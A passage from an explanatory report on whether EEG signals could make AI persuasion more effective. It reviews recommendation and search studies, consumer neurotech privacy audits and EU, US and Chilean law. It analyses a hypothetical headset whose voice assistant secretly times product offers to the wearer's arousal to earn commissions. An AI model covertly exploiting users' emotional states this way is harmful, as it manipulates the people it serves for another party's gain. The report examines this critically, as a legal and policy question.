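so the system expects the viewer to watch just over half. If they watch one and a half times, the error is 1.5 − 0.56 = 0.94. The system then adds one tenth of the error, multiplied by the video's own numbers, to the viewer's scores. Cooking rises from 0.60 to about 0.68, while football hardly changes. If the viewer had skipped the video almost at once, the cooking score would have fallen to about 0.55.

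A real system learns far more numbers than this, and they usually don't have names like "cooking". It also adjusts the videos' numbers, so one viewer's skip improves its predictions for everyone else. It doesn't need any information about why someone stopped watching. A company could use the same method to maximise purchases or petition signatures instead of watch time, as long as it could record them.

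EEG would give the system a different kind of feedback:

| | Behaviour | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Every viewer, every video | Only people wearing a sensor |
| Noise | Accidental taps, habits, leaving a video running | Movement, muscle activity, differences between brains |
| Delay | A skip takes seconds; a purchase may take days | The brain responds in under a second, but a usable score may take many seconds |
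| Cost | Almost nothing, since the app records it anyway | A device for each person, and data to train the decoder |

Neither signal measures persuasion directly. People sometimes keep watching things that annoy them, for example.

### Adding EEG to recommendations

In *EEG-SVRec* (2024), Zhang, Sun and colleagues recorded EEG from 30 students as they used a popular short-video app, swiping and liking as they normally would. The students watched 2,636 different videos, some more than once, for a total of 3,657 viewings. After each session, they rated every video for interest, valence, arousal and other qualities.

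The share of a video that someone watched correlated moderately with their rated interest in it (0.52), as did liking the video (0.56). These correlations leave most of the variation in interest unexplained, so another signal could help predict it.

The researchers then tested five recommendation models with and without EEG. The scores below are averages across the five models. As in the emotion tests, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

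| What the model predicted | Without EEG | With EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Interest | 0.692 | 0.696 |
| Immersion | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Arousal | 0.684 | 0.694 |
| Valence | 0.633 | 0.651 |

When two further ratings, for visuals and sound, are included, EEG improved 29 of the 35 results, but only 11 of the improvements were statistically significant. EEG helped least with likes and interest, and most with valence, which people have fewer ways to express in the app. Much of the gain for valence came from the weakest model, whose score rose from 0.586 to 0.625, while the strongest model's score rose only from 0.665 to 0.666.

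Even these gains probably overstate what a platform would get. The models without EEG used only the identities of the person and the video, not watch time. The EEG also came from the viewing being predicted. A real feed has to choose a video before the viewer reacts to it, and by the time it has the brain response, it also has a record of whether the viewer skipped.

The data were also expensive. Each student received about $60, or roughly 49 cents per viewing, excluding equipment and staff. A platform collects watch time from billions of viewings as a by-product.

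Other researchers have started to build on such recordings. *What Would You Click?* (2026) uses the students' second-by-second engagement scores to train a system that picks personalised video thumbnails. It treats a stretch of high EEG engagement as the correct answer, so good performance on this dataset would not show that people click on the thumbnails. *EE-Motion* (2026) steers music recommendations with live EEG, but describes the readings as a control signal, not validated emotion recognition.

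### Adding EEG to web search

The best test of whether EEG adds information beyond behaviour comes from web search. In *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2023) recorded EEG from 21 people while they searched and clicked on results. The queries were deliberately broad. Someone who types "prophet" might want a religious figure, a film or a poem, and their reactions to the first few results can help a search engine infer which.

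The researchers trained a decoder to estimate from EEG whether a person found each result relevant. They used these estimates and clicks to reorder the results. The scores below are higher when the most relevant pages are near the top, and a perfect order scores 1.

| Results to reorder | Clicks, no EEG | Clicks and EEG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen, same weight on EEG throughout | 0.369 | 0.375 | 1.5% |
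| Not yet seen, weight adjusted to the situation | 0.385 | 0.418 | 8.8% |
| Already seen | 0.716 | 0.769 | 7.4% |

For results the person had not yet seen, clicks without EEG worked better than EEG without clicks, which scored 0.337. With fixed weights, adding EEG helped most before the person had clicked on anything, improving the order of results by 3.7%. After even one click, the improvement was no longer significant.

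EEG was also useful when clicks were misleading. About 22% of clicks led to pages that people rated irrelevant, often because the summary had looked more promising than the page. The more common these bad clicks were, the more EEG improved the order of pages already seen. Some results that people didn't click were relevant, and the decoder could partly detect them.

These results are more encouraging than those for emotion, and the decoder also worked well when trained on other people's data. But the comparison left out how long people stayed on a page, which could reveal many bad clicks without EEG. The 8.8% gain also depended on people sorting the pages by subtopic beforehand. The researchers reordered the pages after the recordings, which required a laboratory cap and half an hour of hair washing.

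### Reading text, voices and faces

Phones already have microphones and cameras, so a persuader could use them to look for unspoken reactions before asking anyone to wear a brain-sensing headband. Text is even easier to collect, because people supply it by taking part in the conversation.

In one example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, a person complains that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The persuader infers that the person cares more about practical effects than principles, and switches from abstract arguments to what protests achieve. A brain signal might show that the person was annoyed, but the remark also shows why.

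Voices and faces can supply some of what text leaves out, such as hesitation or a smile. They are ambiguous, much as EEG is, because people frown when they concentrate as well as when they disagree. The experiment with the empathic robot suggests that detecting an emotion doesn't guarantee a more persuasive reply.

The strongest reason to expect a brain sensor to add something is that people can hide their expressions or stay silent. However, a camera could pick up some of what a forehead sensor detects.

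### Whether behaviour already reveals enough

Behaviour may already capture most of what a persuader can use. The small gains in video recommendation support this, as does the loss of EEG's advantage in search after a single click. So do the persuasion experiments, in which chatbots outperformed experts through text alone and gained little from knowing more about the listener.

The opposing view is that brain signals reveal reactions people never express. The best evidence for this is that EEG helped when searchers hadn't clicked or had clicked on the wrong thing, and that it improved predictions of valence more than predictions of likes. A persuader similarly has little behavior to go on when a new user reads a message and leaves without replying.

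The first conclusion is better supported for people with a long history on a platform, because each new reading has to add to what thousands of recorded choices already show. The second is more plausible for strangers and silent listeners, but the evidence comes from search results and video ratings, not from attempts to persuade anyone.

*Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* proposes an experiment that could settle whether EEG adds anything useful to behavioural data in speech and language support. It would compare a fixed system, one that adapts to behaviour, and the same adaptive system with EEG added. To count as a success, the EEG would have to change the system's decisions in ways that helped the user; accurate decoding alone would not be enough. In a test of persuasion, the changed decisions would instead have to lead more people to change their minds or buy the product than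 when the system used behaviour alone.

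## Devices on sale, the use of their data, and the law

A persuader could use brain signals only on people wearing a sensor, even if those signals revealed more than behaviour does. Anyone can now buy an EEG device without a prescription, usually as an aid to sleep, focus or meditation. Most of the new rules on brain data cover its collection, and far fewer cover its use to influence the person it came from.

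### Headbands, headphones and implants

*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) identified at least 30 neurotechnology products on sale to the public and grouped them into wellness, entertainment and research. The Muse headband that NeuroChat used is a typical wellness product. The Boston company Neurable sells a headset in the form of headphones. According to Scientific American, companies offer live scores for states such as focus, tiredness and anxiety. Ramses Alcaide, Neurable's chief executive, credits AI with making EEG usable in everyday life. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and cleaner recordings alone would not solve the problem of decoding a new wearer's emotions.

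The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, analysed 271 neurotechnology companies and found the market moving towards consumer products, including sensors built into earbuds and glasses. According to its *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*, consumer firms make up 56% to 60% of the industry and have outnumbered medical firms since 2018. But most of the mature companies are medical. The number of companies also doesn't show how many people wear their products, and reliable user numbers are hard to find.

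A large technology company could change that quickly by adding electrodes to something people already wear. Several have shown interest, but their patents and purchases are weaker evidence than products in shops:

| Type of evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Product on sale | Muse headband, Neurable headphones | People can wear it, though its scores may be inaccurate |
| Purchase of a company | Meta bought CTRL-Labs in 2019 for about $1 billion; Snap bought NextMind in 2022 | The buyer thought the technology might be useful |
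| Patent | Apple's 2023 filing for earbuds with EEG sensors | Engineers have a design, which may never reach the shops |
| Marketing claim | Zander Labs' promise of "hyperpersonalization" | The company hopes customers want this |
| Research prototype | NeuroChat, EmotivChat | The system runs with volunteers |

Meta's purchase did lead to a product, a wristband sold since September 2025 that controls the company's display glasses by detecting electrical signals from the muscles that move the fingers. It shows that a company with a huge advertising business can sell a nerve or muscle sensor as an ordinary accessory, although this one doesn't record brain activity.

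Implants are much further from reaching the general public. As of November 2025, no implanted brain-computer interface had approval for general clinical use, according to Scientific American. Neuralink had operated on at least 13 volunteers, and its representatives said more than 10,000 people had joined waiting lists for its trials. China has since become the first country to put a medical brain implant on the market, the Centre for Future Generations reports. Synchron's implant reaches the surface of the brain through a blood vessel, which avoids neurosurgery and might help implants spread.

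In unpublished work, Synchron has also found that it can detect a user's mistake slightly before the user notices it. Its chief executive, Tom Oxley, says the company must decide what to do with this signal. A system could use it to correct typing errors, but he asks whether a user might one day enable a feature that acts on their behalf without their consent.

### What companies may do with the recordings

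Genser and his co-authors work with the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for legal protection of the brain. They read the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 consumer companies.

| What the documents showed | Companies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The company appears to have access to neural data, with no meaningful limits | 29 |
| No public privacy policy covers the device | 8 |
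| The documents explicitly mention neural data | 13 |
| The company can share personal data with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| The company implies that it sells data | 2 |
| The company states that it does not sell data | 4 |
| Customers have an explicit right to delete data | 14 |
| The documents mention encryption | 6 |

For some of the audit's best-known figures, Genser and colleagues counted companies as able to share or sell data if their policies didn't clearly rule it out. They conclude that 29 companies can share data with third parties, but nine of those had unclear policies. Their estimate that more than 85% could sell data combines the two companies that implied they did with 24 that never mentioned selling it. The researchers examined only documents and made no claims about the companies' intentions, so the audit can't show how often companies actually sell brain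 data.

Customers have little to rely on when a company doesn't say what it does with their data. Twelve companies warned that data might pass to a new owner after a merger or sale, so a persuader could acquire years of recordings by buying a headband maker. Seventeen mentioned removing identifying details, but none explained how hard this is with brain data. Pandilova and colleagues could identify people almost perfectly from their EEG, so deleting a name may not make a recording anonymous.

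Nobody appears to have repeated the audit with the same companies, so changes since then are hard to measure. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026), a later look at devices sold without a prescription, describes the familiar problems of ambiguous privacy policies, brain recordings crossing borders, and companies reserving the right to use data for other purposes. Marcello Ienca, whose team found in 2018 that most consumer devices lacked secure data-sharing channels, told *Nature* in 2025 that he believed this had not changed.

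### How neuromarketers use brain data

Neuromarketing firms mostly sell tests of advertisements. They show a draft to volunteers, record EEG and often eye movements, and convert the recordings into second-by-second scores for responses such as attention and emotion. The client then cuts low-scoring scenes or chooses between versions. Some firms now sell software that predicts the scores without testing the advertisement on volunteers.

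The industry's favourite success story is Frito-Lay's late-2000s advertisement for Cheetos, its bright orange snack. A woman in a laundromat takes revenge on a stranger by putting Cheetos in a dryer full of white clothes. A test audience said they disliked the prank, but EEG recordings by the firm NeuroFocus suggested that they had enjoyed it. The usual explanation is that people didn't want to look mean in front of one another. Frito-Lay trusted the brain data and ran the campaign, which won a leading award for advertising research.

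The story shows that brain data can change a company's decision, but not that the decision was right, because Frito-Lay did not run a campaign based on what people had said for comparison. EEG is also better at detecting a strong reaction than at distinguishing delight from disapproval. If embarrassment was the problem, an anonymous questionnaire might have revealed the same thing for much less money.

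Frito-Lay used one audience's reactions to choose an advertisement for everyone else. There appears to be no documented case of a company adapting a sales pitch or political message to an individual's live brain signals. The closest products are sleep headbands that change their sounds in response to EEG, and the closest experiments use chatbots that teach, brainstorm or help design furniture.

This absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a company would have little reason to publish such a system and its users would see only ordinary recommendations. But companies also seem to have little motive to build one, since few people wear the sensors, the emotion readings are poor, and companies can already learn a great deal from clicks and conversations.

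### A sales headset under European law

Suppose a company sells an EEG headset as a focus aid. The headset comes with a voice assistant that recommends products, and the company earns a commission on each sale. The assistant talks about a product while the wearer's arousal is low, then offers to order it when arousal rises. The company tells nobody about this.

In the European Union, the AI Act contains the rules that fit this headset most closely, alongside older laws on data and consumer protection.

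| Rule | Applies from | Effect on the headset |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Stops it only if significant harm is reasonably likely |
| AI Act ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | February 2025 | None if people use it privately at home |
| AI Act duty to tell people about emotion recognition | August 2026 | The company must tell wearers |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk systems | December 2027 | The company must meet safety and documentation requirements |
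| Data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | Applies, but may treat the readings as ordinary personal data |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Could stop misleading or aggressive selling, without a significant-harm test |

The first legal problem is whether EEG counts as biometric data, because the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use such data. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not limit biometric data to information that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) both describe EEG as a source of biometric data. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but the headset's data would very probably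 count as biometric.

Arousal would probably count as an emotion too, because the European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly and includes excitement. The Commission also gives "emotional arousal" as an example of something that exam-monitoring software must not be used to detect in students.

The ban on emotion recognition still wouldn't stop the headset, because it covers only workplaces and educational institutions, where employers and teachers have power over the people they monitor. A call centre may not track its employees' anger, but this ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. The Commission explicitly leaves personalised advertising outside the ban. A school that required its pupils to use a tutor like NeuroChat could break the law, since the Commission counts inferring students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, but a company could use the same signal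 to sell products to the pupils' parents without breaching this ban.

### When influence becomes illegal manipulation

The ban on manipulation applies everywhere, but the European Commission lists four conditions that a case must meet together:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
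3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The headset clearly meets the first condition and probably the second. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The secrecy matters because the Commission treats a system that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support as persuasion, which is lawful.

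On the third condition, it can be enough for a regulator to show that the system is meant to distort behaviour or is likely to do so. The regulator would not have to prove that the company had already changed anyone's behaviour. Regulators normally consider how an average person would respond, but they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. In its defence, the company could argue that its decoder is barely better than guessing and that wearers remained free to say no.

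Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. If each of the 4,000 extra people persuaded in the made-up campaign overpaid by €20, they would lose €80,000 in total. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, but says the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case". A loss of €20 would rarely qualify, however many people suffered it. The ban would be more likely to apply if the assistant sold expensive loans to people already in debt.

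The Commission's examples of acceptable systems confirm how high the threshold is. A music platform may infer its users' moods and recommend songs to match, provided it doesn't expose them to too many depressing ones. A companion chatbot may use emotional technology to be more engaging, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A system that maximised a live engagement score could therefore be legal even if it held people's attention longer than they wanted.

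According to one of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, brain interfaces and virtual reality could make subliminal techniques easier by giving a system more control over what people perceive. The Commission gives the example of a video game, controlled by a headset that detects brain activity, that secretly trains the player's brain to reveal private information such as bank details. But that example concerns stealing information, and the Commission stresses that the Act bans only significantly harmful manipulation, not brain interfaces in general.

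The AI Act's ban is broader in one respect than Ienca's definition of manipulation, which requires intent. The ban can also cover a system that learns manipulative techniques during training without anyone intending it to. Claiming that the behaviour was accidental would help the company only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent serious harm.

The harm test is even harder to apply if the headset is used to promote a candidate instead of a product. The Commission mainly lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and a changed vote is not obviously any of these. A separate ban covers systems that infer individuals' political opinions from biometric data, but a headset could time a political message to the wearer's arousal without inferring their opinions. The EU's regulation on political advertising is stricter, allowing campaigns to target people online only with their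 explicit consent and with data collected from them, and banning profiling that uses special categories of data such as health or political opinions.

### Gaps in the European rules

A company could try to avoid the AI Act's emotion rules by measuring a physical state instead. The Act excludes states such as pain and fatigue from its definition of emotion, mainly so that safety systems can detect drowsy drivers. Nita Farahany worried about a sensor that would let companies wait until someone was tired before selling to them. On its face, such a sensor would not be an emotion recognition system. A related ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, so it would not cover tiredness either. The general ban on manipulation could still apply, but only with proof of significant harm.

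A chatbot that infers feelings from the meaning of typed words also falls outside the definition, because the European Commission does not consider written content biometric. A chatbot that infers them from the rhythm of someone's typing would be covered. This distinction makes sense as a limit on bodily surveillance, but it leaves out the text chatbots that have so far proved most persuasive.

The transparency rule is the one most likely to affect the headset now. The duty to disclose emotion recognition applies from 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists a wearable that infers mood as an example, so the company would have to tell wearers that the headset does this. Yet a notice that the headset "recognises emotions" might not protect them much. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's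 experiment, an AI label alone made no difference, but revealing the chatbot's instructions did. The equivalent here would be to tell wearers that the assistant waits for a surge of arousal before it tries to sell.

The headset would also belong to the AI Act's high-risk category. The European Commission gives the similar example of a smartwatch that monitors mood from voice and heart rate and suggests improvements, which it considers high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

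Until then, ordinary consumer law may work better against the headset than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The European Commission points out that the directive doesn't require significant harm, so a regulator could in principle use it against practices that cause many small losses. However, violating the AI Act's bans can bring a larger fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

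### The United States, Chile and UNESCO

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including those involving brain data. The agency would have an obvious case against the secret sales system if the headset's maker had promised to use its readings only for wellness, but a less clear one if the small print mentioned "personalised recommendations".

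Some states have gone further. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for the headset:

- In Colorado, companies need consent to process sensitive data, but neural data qualifies only if the company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. An assistant that reads arousal might not count.
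- California has no identification requirement and covers signals from the whole nervous system. Consumers can tell a company to limit how it uses the data, but the company doesn't always need their permission first. The definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.
- Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord. A headset would count, but a wristband like Meta's probably wouldn't.

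The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, observes that most of these laws simply add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data, which he considers insufficient. Farahany and Ienca raise the related objection that the laws protect recordings but still let a company combine a recording with other data, infer something about a person's mental health or politics, and use or sell the inference.

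California may add more rules. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported in August that the state was moving to regulate neurotechnology, including employers' access to brain data. In September 2025, three U.S. senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to govern neural data and to report on high-risk uses, including manipulation by AI. Any new limits on the headset under the bill would come after that report.

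In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from Emotiv and sued the company over its handling of the recordings of his brain activity. Emotiv argued that it could use anonymised data for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi, holding that people must know about and agree to new uses of their data. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

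The ruling shows that a court can protect brain data collected by a consumer headset, but the case concerned storage and research. Nobody had accused Emotiv of using Girardi's brain signals to influence him. If the maker of the sales headset obtained specific consent for "adaptive recommendations", a wearer would have much weaker grounds for complaint under the ruling.

In November 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It contains more than 100 recommendations for governments and, unlike most of the privacy laws, deals directly with influence. It calls for stricter regulation of products that may affect behaviour or encourage addiction, and it addresses marketing to people in their dreams, as in the Coors experiment that troubled Farahany. It also calls for explicit consent and warns against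 using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. The recommendations are not legally binding, so a country would have to turn them into law before it could use them to stop the sales headset.

### Collecting data and using it to influence

A company could comply with strict rules on collection and still build the sales headset. It could process every reading inside the device, delete it after one second, send it to no one and never learn the wearer's name. The assistant could still use each reading to time its offer. Farahany told *Nature* that she used to worry mainly about data leaving the device, but "I think I worry a lot more about what happens on the device now."

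A hospital might keep years of brain recordings and share them widely for research without anybody trying to persuade the patients. Partly for this reason, The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for regulating how brain data is used, and says such laws would protect basic researchers without halting science.

Rules on collection have practical advantages. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a company stored a file or obtained consent than whether an assistant chose its words to exploit someone's mood. These rules also limit the recordings available for training better decoders. And if no sensor reading reaches the assistant, nobody has to argue about whether it caused significant harm.

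### Whether people need new rights

Supporters of new rights argue that existing laws were written for different technologies and leave the status of brain data uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations notes that brain data may sometimes count as health or biometric data under the GDPR, but may get no special protection in many non-medical cases. It proposes amending the GDPR either to name brain data or to protect inferences about mental states. JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) reports that a United Nations expert on privacy has called for a specific framework for neurotechnology and for states to recognise neurodata as highly sensitive.

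There is also a moral argument for treating brain data differently. People can't choose whether their brains respond to an advertisement the way they can choose whether to click on it, so a company that uses those responses gets information that its customers could withhold only by taking off the headset.

Opponents of new rights argue that privacy and freedom of thought already protect people from intrusion into their minds, and that applying those rights to new devices is the harder task. The United Nations Human Rights Council has asked its advisory committee to draft guidelines on how existing human rights law covers neurotechnology. Rights specific to the brain could also protect people unevenly. Two assistants might make a person the same offer at the same moment, one because of an EEG reading and the other because of a pause in typing. A right to "neural" privacy would help only with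 the first, although the effect on the person would be identical.

For persuasion, the second argument seems stronger. The main European ban does not cover the sales headset because the harm to each wearer is small, and a new right to mental privacy would not change that if the wearer had clicked "agree". Farahany's proposed duty of loyalty would address the problem more directly. A company obliged to act in its users' interests could not use their arousal to earn a commission, and a court would not need to decide whether €20 was a significant loss. It would be hard, though, to decide what loyalty requires when people enjoy the recommendations or get the headset free in exchange for them.

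In a September 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the European Group on Ethics urges governments to look beyond data protection and coordinate policy across many areas of regulation, because business practices and institutions shape neurotechnology as much as the devices do. The group also calls for early action in proportion to both current capabilities and plausible future ones. Under this approach, regulators of the sales headset would have to examine the commission as well as the sensor, because the commission is the reason the assistant would wait for the wearer to get excited.
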